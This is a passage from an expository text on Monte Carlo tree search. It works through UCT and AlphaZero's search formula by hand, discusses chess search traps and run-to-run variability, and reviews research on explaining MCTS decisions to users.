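2. **Expansion.** Add an untried move, and the position it leads to, to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there, play random moves for both sides until the game ends. This is called a playout.
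4. **Backing up.** Go back along the path, adding one visit to every move on it and one win to the moves of the side that won.

For selection, UCT gives every move the score

$$\frac{W}{n}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the move, $W$ is the number of those visits that ended in a win for the player making it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the position before it. The search follows the move with the highest score, after trying each move once. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with few visits, and it grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere, so the search never drops a move for good. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

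Kocsis and Szepesvári adapted the formula from a problem about slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to keep testing the ones that look worse, but each test costs money. UCT treats every position as a separate row of machines, with one machine for each move.

### Seven iterations by hand

Suppose a program can play A or B, and $c$ is 1. The playout results below are invented, and the scores follow from the formula.

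| Iteration | Score of A | Score of B | Path | Playout | A: wins/visits | B: wins/visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | A | win | 1/1 | 0/0 |
| 2 | – | untried | B | loss | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83 | A, a1 | loss | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.05 | A, a2 | win | 2/3 | 0/1 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.18 | A, a1, next move | loss | 2/4 | 0/1 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 1.27 | B, b1 | win | 2/4 | 1/2 |
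| 7 | 1.17 | 1.45 | B, b2 | win | 2/4 | 2/3 |

In iteration 3, both moves have one visit and the same second term, $\sqrt{\ln 2}$ or 0.83, so A leads because it won its playout. In iteration 5, the search reaches A and picks a1 as the opponent's reply, because the opponent won after a1 and lost after a2. By iteration 6, A's four visits have shrunk its second term so much that the search tries B again, although B has never won a playout.

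If the search stops here, the move played depends on the program's rule for choosing it. A has more visits, but B has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.50. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version returns the move with the highest average, so it would play B. Many later programs play the most visited move, which is A. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) says that UCT's rule for the final move "was never properly specified" and that applications use different rules.

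The argument for counting visits is that a high average can come from a few lucky playouts, as B's may have, while a move can collect thousands of visits only if its average stays high. The two rules usually select the same move after a long search. The Go program Erica kept searching whenever they selected different moves, which raised its winning rate against the program GNU Go from 47 to 55 per cent.

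The visit rule makes the decision awkward to inspect because the program can reject a move that scored higher in its own figures, and an inspector needs to know the order in which the results arrived to see why. A was ahead on visits partly because it won its first playout and B lost its first. If those two results had been reversed, iteration 3 would have gone to B.

### An average in place of a line of play

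A minimax score comes from one end state, and a person who doubts the score can inspect that position. In MCTS, a move's value is an average over every playout that passed through it, so any single playout has little effect on it. After 10,000 visits, turning one win into a loss lowers the average by 0.0001.

A person can still trace a principal variation through the tree by taking the most visited move at each turn. But the first move's value doesn't come from the result at the end of that line, and the line itself may change. According to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), when the search in a two-player game finds a good answer to one of the opponent's replies, the formula switches to another reply for the opponent. The search can therefore keep moving between lines instead of settling on one.

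A single playout is a poor reason for choosing a move, since no competent player moves at random. Somewhat surprisingly, playouts still contain useful information. Ramanujan and colleagues had UCT play chess against minimax programs that examined about as many positions as UCT and, like it, had no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The minimax programs used a single random playout to judge each position where they stopped searching. Counting a draw as half a win, UCT scored 74 per cent against a search two moves deep, 94 per cent against four and 96 per cent against six, over 100 games at each depth.

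People usually ask about the moves a program did not choose, which have the fewest samples. In a long search, the moves' selection scores end up roughly equal because the search always tries the move with the highest score. Suppose move A's average settles at 0.58 and move B's at 0.30, with $c=1$. Setting their scores equal gives B only about 95 visits after 10,000 iterations. If the playouts were independent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.01 for A and 0.09 for B. If B allows thirty replies, each has had about three playouts on average.

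An answer to "why not B?" can therefore draw on only 1 per cent of the search. The margin of error is still narrow enough to show that B did worse than A in the playouts, but three playouts per reply are too few to show what is wrong with B. The same problem arises far down the branches of the chosen move. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) warns that the estimates at the ends of the tree rest on a few simulations and are usually very uncertain.

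### The one reply in thirty

An average can also be misleading when there are plenty of samples. Suppose a move allows thirty replies. One of them beats the program at once, and after any of the others the program wins 60 per cent of random playouts. Random play then gives the move a value of

$$\tfrac{29}{30}\times 0.6 = 0.58,$$

which looks healthy. A competent opponent will play the one winning reply, so the minimax value is a loss, or 0 on this scale. More random playouts would only measure the 0.58 more precisely.

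The tree corrects the mistake because selection on the opponent's turns favours replies that win for the opponent. The next table shows roughly how the correction proceeds if $c$ is 1 and the other replies stay at 60 per cent.

| Visits to the move | Visits to the winning reply | Average for the program |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 9,330 | 0.04 |

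If another move has a steady average of 0.50, the bad move will have the higher average until it has had about 170 visits. A program that runs out of time before then will play the bad move. A program that chooses the most-visited move needs even longer to avoid it, because the other move must first catch up in visits.

This case is easy because the refutation is a single move. When a refutation takes several accurate moves in a row, the first looks ordinary until the search has found the rest. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied such positions in chess and called them search traps. In a level-$k$ trap, the opponent can force a win within $k$ moves, counting both sides. A minimax search of depth $k+1$, starting one move earlier, always finds the win.

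Such traps were common even in strong play. The researchers examined the position after 47 moves in each of 200 grandmaster games, again counting moves by both sides. In about 12 per cent of these positions, the player to move could step into a trap of level 5 or lower.

They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find a trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should get −1.

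| Level of trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | 0.167 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | 0.032 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | 0.010 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | 0.007 |

UCT always ranked the trap move below its top-ranked move, but at levels 5 and 7 it rated the two almost equally, even though the trap move led to a forced loss. The figures come from one board per level, so the exact differences are not very reliable.

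More time did not reliably help. The researchers started UCT inside the trap, so that every iteration passed through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon detected the level-3 trap, but at levels 5 and 7 its value estimate generally stayed above −0.15. It was searching too deep. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95 per cent of its effort went to positions more than seven moves deep, some as deep as 20.

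Averaging also makes recovery slow once the search has found the truth. Ramanujan and colleagues give a formula for this. If a move has an average of $v$ after $m$ visits, and every later visit is a win worth 1, the number of further visits it needs to reach an average of $\tau$ is

$$m\,\frac{\tau-v}{1-\tau}.$$

A winning move that has averaged 0 over 1,000 visits needs about 2,333 wins in a row to raise its average to 0.7. Replacing averages with minimax values could reduce this delay, but those values swing with every lucky playout. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tested both methods with plain random sampling on artificial games, minimax values led to the wrong move more often than averages did.

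The uneven tree and the averaging must account for at least part of this weakness, because UCT remained weak when Ramanujan and colleagues replaced its random playouts with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. That version was much stronger than ordinary UCT, but with 50,000 iterations it played only about as well as a minimax search two moves deep with the same function.

The type of game matters too. Shallow traps are rare in Go because the outcome depends on territory across the whole board, whereas a chess game can end suddenly because of one piece. Ramanujan and Selman's *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* found that UCT and minimax both play quite well in Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits. These experiments used plain UCT, without the neural networks that later guided the search in AlphaZero.

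One remedy is to restore a little exhaustive search. Ramanujan and colleagues replaced random playouts with games between two players who each searched two moves ahead. On a typical grandmaster position, these playouts ranked the moves almost the same way as a search eight moves deep. *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (Qian, Miller and Zhao, 2025) similarly adds shallow minimax searches to the playouts in a version of checkers with three players on each side.

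### Fewer positions, but no proof

Sampling can save a lot of computation. Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with alpha-beta on artificial games in which every move has a hidden number and the total decides the winner. UCT's error rate fell to zero after about as many end states as alpha-beta needed, and UCT needed fewer if a small error rate was acceptable. The number of iterations grew roughly as $b^{d/2}$, for $b$ moves per position and a depth of $d$. With eight moves per position and a depth of eight, $b^{d/2}$ is 4,096, while the full tree has almost 16.8 million end states.

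A finished alpha-beta search contains a proof that no other move scores higher at its depth and under its evaluation function, but a UCT tree with three playouts for each reply has no conclusive answer to any of those replies.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing the wrong move shrinks to zero as the iterations continue, but users can't tell from the proof whether a particular search has run for long enough. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed a game for which the time UCT needs grows as a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\cdots))$, with about one exponential for each level of depth. Ramanujan and colleagues object that worst cases like this don't explain why UCT does so well in Go with a limited number of iterations. Their objection is fair, but a user relying on a particular decision still has to know whether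 it is one of the bad cases.

### Two runs, two decisions

Suppose two moves win 55 and 50 per cent of random playouts, and a program samples each 100 times. The worse move will finish ahead in roughly a quarter of runs. With 1,000 playouts each, this happens in about one run in 80. UCT increases the effect of chance because it uses early results to choose where to sample next. Baier and Kaisers note that two runs of MCTS on the same problem may build different trees and choose different actions.

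To measure how much early luck matters, Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial games in which the left move wins with accurate play, while the right move loses but looks better on average. In one version, the winning plan after the left move was short and the refutation of the right move was deep. UCT needed 560 iterations on average to settle on the winning move if the first few playouts happened to favour it, and 3,800 if they favoured the losing move. When the winning plan itself was deep, the search took at least 16,000 iterations either way, and early luck made little difference. Results also varied in the chess experiments, where some runs detected the level-7 trap after about five times minimax's effort and others never did.

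When runs disagree about which move to play, the choice can matter even if the moves' averages are nearly equal, because the averages are not always a reliable guide to the moves' quality. At level 5, for example, UCT's values for its favourite move and for a forced loss were only 0.010 apart.

A programmer can make a run repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number from which computers usually calculate "random" numbers. With the same seed, a program will build the same tree again, as long as it uses one processor thread and a fixed number of iterations. This helps programmers find bugs and lets an auditor confirm what the program did. But if the program chooses action A with one seed and action B with another, the seed is part of the explanation for why it chose A.

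Repeating the search with many seeds is more informative. If the search picks A in 98 of 100 runs, the choice wasn't an accident of sampling, but if it picks A in only 55, the choice nearly was. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the move is good, though, because a move that leads into a trap UCT almost always misses will look good with almost every seed.

### Can people read the statistics?

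One argument for MCTS is that its numbers are easy to understand. "This move won 58 per cent of 9,900 playouts" is much easier to interpret than a neural network's weights. MCTS also has an advantage over alpha-beta, whose pruning often leaves only a bound on the value of a rejected move. MCTS gives every move an estimate and a visit count that indicates how far to trust it.

The 58 per cent is the share of wins in the playouts that the search happened to run. Those playouts mix good replies with terrible ones, so the figure isn't the chance of beating a competent opponent. In the example with thirty replies, 10,000 purely random playouts would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.59, although the true value is 0. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for opponents who play better than random.

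The interval may not measure even luck accurately, because the standard formula assumes independent playouts from the same distribution. In a growing tree, earlier results determine which replies the search samples next, so the distribution drifts. Coquelin and Munos conclude that UCT's bound may not be a true confidence bound. Kocsis and Szepesvári knew about the drift and proved that a suitable constant $c$ still gives a valid bound, but programmers often choose $c$ for playing strength. Ramanujan and colleagues, for example, chose 0.4 for chess by experiment.

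Visit counts sometimes show why a move was rejected. After 10,000 visits in the thirty-reply example, about 93 per cent have gone to the reply that beats the program. Anyone who looks one move further down the tree will find that reply and can cite it as the reason, just as they could with minimax. When the visits are spread evenly over thirty replies, no single reply explains the decision, and the only reason available is the move's average result.

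## Explaining a Monte Carlo search tree to its users

Most people who depend on a Monte Carlo search see only the chosen action, not the thousands of positions, visit counts and averages behind it. *Explainable Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) proposed a new field of research to change this. It argued that work on explaining AI had concentrated on neural networks and neglected another "black box", the large tree of actions, states, observations and rewards that a search program builds.

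Some existing methods for explaining programs that make a series of decisions describe a program's whole strategy, and others explain a single decision by pointing to whatever influenced it most. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess tutor whose student asks about a move. The student wants to know what could happen next and how the program compared the possibilities. The student doesn't want a general account of how the tutor plays, and would learn little from hearing that the upper left corner of the board mattered most. A search tree records those possibilities and comparisons, unlike a network that turns positions directly into moves.

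But the tree may not contain the best reason. A good search spends little time on bad moves, so the program may never have examined the positions that show why a move is bad. Suppose the student asks why the tutor recommends such a timid move when it could capture the enemy queen. The capture might lose so obviously that a search guided by chess knowledge skipped it. To answer, the program has to search the capture now, and it might find that the student was right. Baier and Kaisers therefore treat explanation as a conversation in which both sides can learn. They note that researchers in classical planning usually assume that the plan is optimal and that only the user needs correcting.

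### Two operations and six commands

In a companion paper, Baier and Kaisers built explanation tools for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough, in which players race to get a piece to the far side of the board. The tools use *tree simplification* to pick out the few positions and moves worth showing, and *subtree summarisation* to condense everything below each of them into a few figures. A programmer lists in advance some situations that players recognise as good or bad, such as the opponent completing a row of four, and the figures show how many simulations reached them.

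Suppose a Connect Four program prefers move d3 after simulating it 8,000 times, and a player asks about b4, which it simulated 100 times. Simplification keeps only the present position and the two that these moves lead to. If the opponent completed a particular row in 800 simulations of d3 and 30 of b4, the summary is that b4 raises the risk of that row from 10 to 30 per cent. The 30 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points because it comes from only 100 simulations.

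Users ask for explanations with six main commands:

| Command | The user's question | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| explain decision | Why this move? | Shows the expected line of play and its alternatives, then compares the move with all the others together |
| why not | Why not that move? | Compares the two moves and what is likely to follow each |
| explore | What would you do if this happened? | Lets the user walk through the finished tree and ask about any position in it |
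| think about | Would more thought change your choice? | Runs extra simulations of a move the user names |
| expect response | What if the opponent always answers like this? | Searches again with that reply fixed |
| search together | What if I helped? | Searches again and asks the user for advice at important positions |

The answers combine text with pictures. In Connect Four, a heat map shows how strongly owning each square correlates with winning. In Breakthrough, the program shows how strongly each piece's survival correlates with winning. It ranks moves using confidence intervals, so it can report that a second move might be as good as the first.

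These pictures can mislead. A square may correlate with winning because the player who is already ahead tends to get it. The percentages also come from partly random games, so a competent opponent might bring about every time a danger that occurs in 30 per cent of those games.

Unlike the earlier commands, the last three each start a new search. Baier and Kaisers included "think about" because MCTS can give a move too few simulations if the first few happen to go badly. If the move overtakes the favourite after 5,000 more, the user has learned something useful about the position. But the new simulations can't be the reason for the original choice, because the program ran them after making it. A faithful explanation of that choice would be that the search had given the move too few simulations.

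Baier and Kaisers left it to later work to test their tools on users.

### Which explanations do people find useful?

Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, asked 22 university students and employees to rate explanations of MCTS in SameGame, a one-player puzzle in which the player removes groups of touching blocks of the same colour. Removing a group of $n$ blocks scores $(n-2)^2$ points. Eighteen participants called themselves experienced in AI, but most were new to the game.

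The nine types of explanation differed in the information they gave and the moves they covered. Some gave statistics from the search, for example that move F11 had the highest maximum score, 1,481. Others described the board, for example that F11 would leave bigger groups, and the rest did both. An explanation could cover the move alone, compare it with its alternatives, or follow the expected sequence of moves. The table gives the average usefulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

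| Scope | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Compared with alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Expected sequence | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Participants clearly preferred explanations about the board, which Sironi and colleagues suggest are closer to how people analyse the game. But the program recommended F11 because of its score. Group sizes had some indirect influence, since the simulations favoured moves that build large groups, but the program didn't compare moves by their group sizes. The participants therefore gave their lowest ratings to the explanations that came closest to reporting how the program decided. The differences between individual types of explanation are less certain, because each type appeared with only one board position and some positions may be easier to explain.

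Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately flawed explanation in the questionnaire, written by hand, that gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. It still averaged 3.45 for usefulness, higher than four of the nine genuine types, and 3.55 for understandability. They suspect that its length made it look complete and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense.

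The result shows that a high usefulness rating is poor evidence that an explanation is correct or that anyone has checked it. Nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, so we can't tell from the result how many could have found this one.

### Temporal logic for transit dispatchers

A wrong explanation can do more harm in paratransit, a service whose vehicles pick up passengers on request, than in SameGame. An, Baier and colleagues (2024) studied paratransit in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*. When a request arrives, MCTS simulates future requests and assigns the passenger to a vehicle. A dispatcher may want to know why MCTS did not choose a closer vehicle.

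The explainer translates such questions into *computation tree logic*, a formal language for statements about branching futures. The letter A means "on every branch" and E means "on at least one branch". After either of them, X means "in the next state", F "at some point" and G "always". The formula

$$\text{AG}\,(t_{\text{est}}\le t_d+t_a)$$

therefore means that on every branch, in every state, the estimated arrival time $t_{\text{est}}$ is no later than the requested drop-off time $t_d$ plus an allowed delay $t_a$.

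To answer "Why not vehicle 2?", the program works through the following steps:

1. It fills in formulas for vehicle 2, covering its capacity and its punctuality.
2. It checks the capacity formula in the search tree. If the vehicle would be too full, that is the answer.
3. If not, it checks the punctuality formulas and records each violation and its size.
4. It puts the share of violations, their average size and their range into a prepared text.

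If the search has barely explored vehicle 2, the dispatcher can ask for more about that option, and the program searches further from there.

Some of the answers are as definite as those in classical planning. If vehicle 2 is already full, more sampling will not change that. Answers about punctuality are less certain, because "on every branch" covers only the branches in the tree. Even if 150 independently sampled futures contained no late arrival, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent.

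The wording of explanations also needs care. In a sample answer based on about 150 simulated futures, the passenger arrives late about 10 per cent of the time, and the "expected delay" is 23 minutes. According to An and colleagues' description of the calculation, this figure averages only the late trips. If punctual trips were included as zero, the average would be about 2 minutes, which a dispatcher might find much more acceptable.

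An and colleagues surveyed 82 people, about 40 per cent of whom said they knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The participants read descriptions of five scenarios and compared the text explanations with a map like those on current dispatching screens and with a diagram of the search tree. They preferred the text in every scenario, finding it easier to understand, more satisfying, more complete and more helpful in assessing the algorithm's reliability. This preference was stronger among people who didn't know MCTS.

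This is fairly good evidence that people would rather read such a text than a raw search tree. The question about reliability comes closest to measuring inspection, but it records whether participants *felt* able to judge the algorithm. To find out whether they could judge it, the researchers would have needed to include bad assignments and count how many people rejected them.

### Adding a language model

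*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an explainer that lets users ask questions in their own words, whereas the 2024 explainer accepted only questions that fitted its templates. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the matching logical statement. Ordinary code checks the statement against the tree, and the model turns the result into an answer. For general questions about the service or about MCTS, the model draws on a collection of background notes totalling about 3,000 words.

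This division of labour makes sense because the model doesn't have to calculate anything from the tree. It can still misinterpret the question or misreport the result.

An and colleagues wrote 620 test questions with reference answers and ran each question three times. They used two automatic measures: FactCC, which estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. With one attempt counted per question, GPT-4o scored 42 per cent on FactCC by itself and 72 per cent with the framework, while Llama 3.1 went from 26 to 68 per cent. These are big improvements, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed the check. FactCC also makes mistakes, so it may have failed some correct answers and passed some wrong ones.

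*LogiEx* (2026), a fuller version from the same group, reports up to 7.9 times higher semantic similarity than plain language models. The same ratio appears in the 2025 results for Llama with three attempts. Llama's BERTScore result rose from 12 to 98 per cent, so the ratio is large partly because the plain model scored so low. *LogiEx* also lets users start new searches under conditions they choose, and practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives they saw.

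### Shrinking the tree

Someone still has to decide which parts of a tree an explanation should include. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) uses information theory to simplify the tree and shows that a program can calculate basic quantities for this during the search with little extra computation.

Entropy, the best-known measure in information theory, illustrates how this could work. It is low when most visits go to one reply and high when they are spread evenly. For example, two positions might each have thirty replies and 10,000 visits. If the visits in the first are spread evenly, its entropy is 4.9 bits. If 9,330 visits in the second go to one reply and the other replies share the rest, its entropy is about 0.7 bits. An explainer could reduce the second position to its main reply without losing much, but could not do the same for the first. The 2024 paper concentrates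 on theory and examples, so it is still unclear whether readers understand the reduced trees any better.

Companies use process mining to reconstruct how work gets done from records of events, such as the stages an invoice passes through. Qian and colleagues apply it to their small version of checkers to explain the players' strategies, in work they describe as ongoing. This method is better suited to showing how a program tends to play than to explaining a particular move.

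### Eighty-nine winning moves in a balanced position

Many of these methods need an expert who can specify which features or constraints matter. This is a problem for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, some of which have no experts. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) instead uses information from common additions to MCTS that work in any game.

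One addition to MCTS records results that the search has proved. In an example from the game Breakthrough, a move had an average equivalent to winning 73 per cent of its 204 simulations, but the search had also proved that the move wins by force. The program can then report a win in two turns, a definite reason of the kind that plain MCTS often lacks.

Their example from Gomoku is much less convincing. In this game, two players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row. After 4,671 iterations, the program sorted Black's 221 possible moves like this:

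| Label | Number of moves |
|---|---|
| Highly likely win | 89 |
| Slight advantage | 5 |
| Balanced | 22 |
| Slight disadvantage | 21 |
| Highly likely loss | 84 |

In the same explanation, the position is "balanced" and the chosen move, K12, has a 54.91 per cent chance of winning. The explanation contradicts itself, because if even one move were highly likely to win, Black could play it and the position would be excellent for Black. The 84 likely losses are also hard to believe, because 221 possible moves on a standard 225-point board means that the players have placed only four stones.

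Small samples almost certainly explain the labels. K12 had 1,111 visits, and the paper gives counts for two other moves, E12 (95) and K14 (5). Unless some visits carried over from an earlier turn, the remaining 218 moves shared 3,460 visits, an average of about 16 each, and MCTS spreads its visits very unevenly. A move with one simulation has a win rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. If many roughly equal moves had one simulation each, about half would look like certain wins and half like certain losses, which is close to the actual split of 89 to 84.

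The explanation also describes M14, the best-looking alternative, as better than K12 by 45.09 percentage points. That puts M14's win rate at exactly 100 per cent, so it had won every one of its simulations. Kowalski and colleagues don't print how many there were, but a single winning simulation would be enough to produce that figure. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true win rate would then run from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

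MCTS normally returns quickly to a move with a perfect record. GRAVE, another addition in this example, is probably why it did not return to M14. GRAVE gives each move a second average, which also includes simulations where the player made the move later in the game. For K14, this raises the number of results from 5 to 1,090. The search relies mainly on this second average while a move has few visits of its own, and M14's second average was slightly lower than K12's.

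So the search gave M14's perfect record very little weight, while the program that wrote the explanation treated it as reliable. The explanation does mention the second average, but readers will not understand why a 2.94 per cent disadvantage outweighed a 45-point advantage unless they also see the number of simulations behind each figure. The program could avoid the problem by labelling a move only after a minimum number of visits, or by using confidence intervals as Baier and Kaisers did.

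### Two risk rates for the same move

Kowalski and colleagues hope to use language models to make their repetitive, technical texts more readable. However, an example in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) shows that fluent text can contain errors of its own. To avoid rewriting logical templates for every new task, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues had a language model write answers directly from the recorded statistics. If the tree has too little evidence to answer a question, the system can run more simulations first.

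They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent tries to cross ice to a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent doesn't always move in the direction it chooses. The test had 21 handwritten questions, each with a saved search tree. The model correctly identified the state a question was about in 20 cases, but the action in only 15.

One of the printed answers explains why the agent went left. It gives some of its figures twice, first in a paragraph of reasons and then in a list of data:

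| Move | Average value | Risk in the paragraph | Risk in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

According to the answer, the agent rejected "down" partly because of its high risk. If the paragraph is right, "down" was the safest of the three moves and its risk was a reason to choose it, but if the list is right, "down" was the most dangerous. A reader can't tell which figure is correct without looking at the tree.

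Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being too long and for leaving out one of the available moves, but they don't mention the conflicting figures. Their evaluation could not have caught the conflict, because they checked only whether an answer mentioned the agent's action, the risk and any move the user had asked about. A program could catch this sort of mistake by comparing every number in an answer with the saved tree.

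The paper's text and table also report different evaluation results. According to the text, 15 of the 21 answers mentioned the agent's action, but the table gives 16. For the move the user asked about, the text gives 16 out of 18 and the table gives 19 out of 19. The table lists 15 answers that passed all the checks, so the first number in the text may come from the wrong row. The discrepancies are small, but the test was also small. Lu and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and plan user studies.

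### Can users predict the program or catch its mistakes?

These evaluations measured how much people liked the explanations, how closely the texts matched reference answers, or whether certain items appeared in them. Those measures are reasonable early on, since nobody will use an explanation they can't understand. But none of the evaluations tested whether people could predict what the program would do next or notice when it was wrong, and an operator has to notice a bad decision before overruling it.

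Baier and Kaisers describe two projects from 2020 whose aims were closer to this. One displayed a simplified search tree to help people find flaws in a program that plays a strategy game. The other tried to teach people strategy in simulated curling by showing them shots with similar-looking outcomes but very different values. The strategy-game display covered only two steps of look-ahead and the curling examples only one, so success with either would not show whether people can find a mistake deep in a large tree.

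A simple way to test prediction would be to show everyone the same decisions, give explanations to only half the participants, then change the position slightly and ask what the program will do. To test error-catching, researchers could use the chess traps that Ramanujan and colleagues studied, where the right answer is known. Participants would see some good moves and some that lose by force, and decide which to accept.

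Explanations taken only from the finished tree would probably handle the deeper traps poorly. UCT rated the losing move in the level-5 trap almost as highly as its top choice, and an accurate summary of that tree would repeat the error. The explainer could warn that the samples were small, but to show why the move loses, someone would have to search further, either with a command like "think about" or by playing the move out on a board.

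## AlphaZero and Stockfish: search guided by neural networks

Plain Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by playing partly random games, so its averages depend on luck and on replies that no competent player would choose. DeepMind's AlphaZero kept the tree but replaced the random games with a neural network's estimates. This removed most of the luck, but nobody can trace how the network produces its estimates the way an engineer could with Deep Blue's.

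*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Training adjusts the values towards the results of the games. It adjusts the probabilities towards how often the search visited each move, so the network learns to predict which moves a search would prefer.

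### How the network guides the search

Each iteration follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the average of every move on the path. To choose which move to follow, the search picks the highest score according to a formula that AlphaZero took over from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero. In a simple form, it is

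$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far (0 if the search hasn't tried it) and $P$ is the network's probability for the move. As in UCT, $n$ and $N$ count the visits to the move and to the position before it, and $c$ sets how much the second term matters. A move with a high probability gets attention early, but it keeps that attention only if its average holds up.

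Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2, and $c$ is 1. The network's values in this table are invented, and everything else is calculated from the formula. All values are from the program's point of view, and $N$ starts at 1 because the network has already evaluated the current position.

| Iteration | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Network's value | A: visits, average | B: visits, average |
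|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | +0.2 | 1, +0.20 | 0, – |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.28 | A, then reply a1 | −0.6 | 2, −0.20 | 0, – |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.35 | B | +0.3 | 2, −0.20 | 1, +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | B | +0.4 | 2, −0.20 | 2, +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | B | +0.2 | 2, −0.20 | 3, +0.30 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | A | −0.5 | 3, −0.30 | 3, +0.30 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.43 | B | +0.3 | 3, −0.30 | 4, +0.30 |
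| 8 | 0.27 | 0.41 | B | +0.3 | 3, −0.30 | 5, +0.30 |

In matches AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so here it would play B, although the network had favoured A by four to one. The tree shows that A fell behind because the position after reply a1 got a bad value, −0.6, but it can't show why the position got that value. The network calculates it using millions of weights, without a list of features.

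AlphaZero uses randomness to vary its games during training, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the trained program's play is deterministic on given hardware. Although the method is called Monte Carlo tree search, an inspector who repeats a search on the same hardware should get the same tree, and doesn't need a random seed to explain the result.

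However, parts of the tree may be missing, because AlphaZero's search can skip a move to which the network gives a low probability, whereas plain UCT tries every move at least once. If the leading move has an average value of 0.3 and an untried move has a probability of 0.001, the untried move's score after $N$ visits is $0.001\sqrt{N}$, so the search first tries it after about 90,000 visits. AlphaZero could exceed that number in a match, where it had time to search millions of positions per move, but its training searches stopped at 800 iterations. Someone inspecting such a short search to learn why it didn't choose that move will find an empty branch and a probability of 0.001.

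### Move 37

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game is the most famous decision by a program of this kind. AlphaGo put a stone further from the edge than players thought sensible at that stage. According to Schut and colleagues, the move completely surprised both the commentators and Lee, and people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

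David Silver, who led the project, told Wired that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's network had first learned from human games, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of how odd the move would look to people, and it explains their surprise. A low probability steers the search away from a move, so AlphaGo must have played this one because the positions that followed scored well.

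The visit counts and averages would accurately explain why the program chose a move, but a Go player wants to know the move's purpose. A high average looks the same whether the move captures a large group or slightly strengthens a player's influence over the centre. Commentators could work out a purpose afterwards, and they may well have been right about the position, but their explanation came from their own knowledge of Go.

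AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning could also be wrong without observers being able to tell. It lost the fourth game after a mistake on move 79. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had put its chance of winning at around 70 per cent at that point, and that the estimate collapsed only at about move 87. Anyone watching it would have had no warning of the mistake for about eight moves.

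AlphaGo's network did not replace anything readable, because Go never had a good hand-written evaluation function. Chess did.

### A thousandth of the positions

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, the open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. Much like Deep Blue, Stockfish 8 used alpha-beta search and scored each position with a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. In 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

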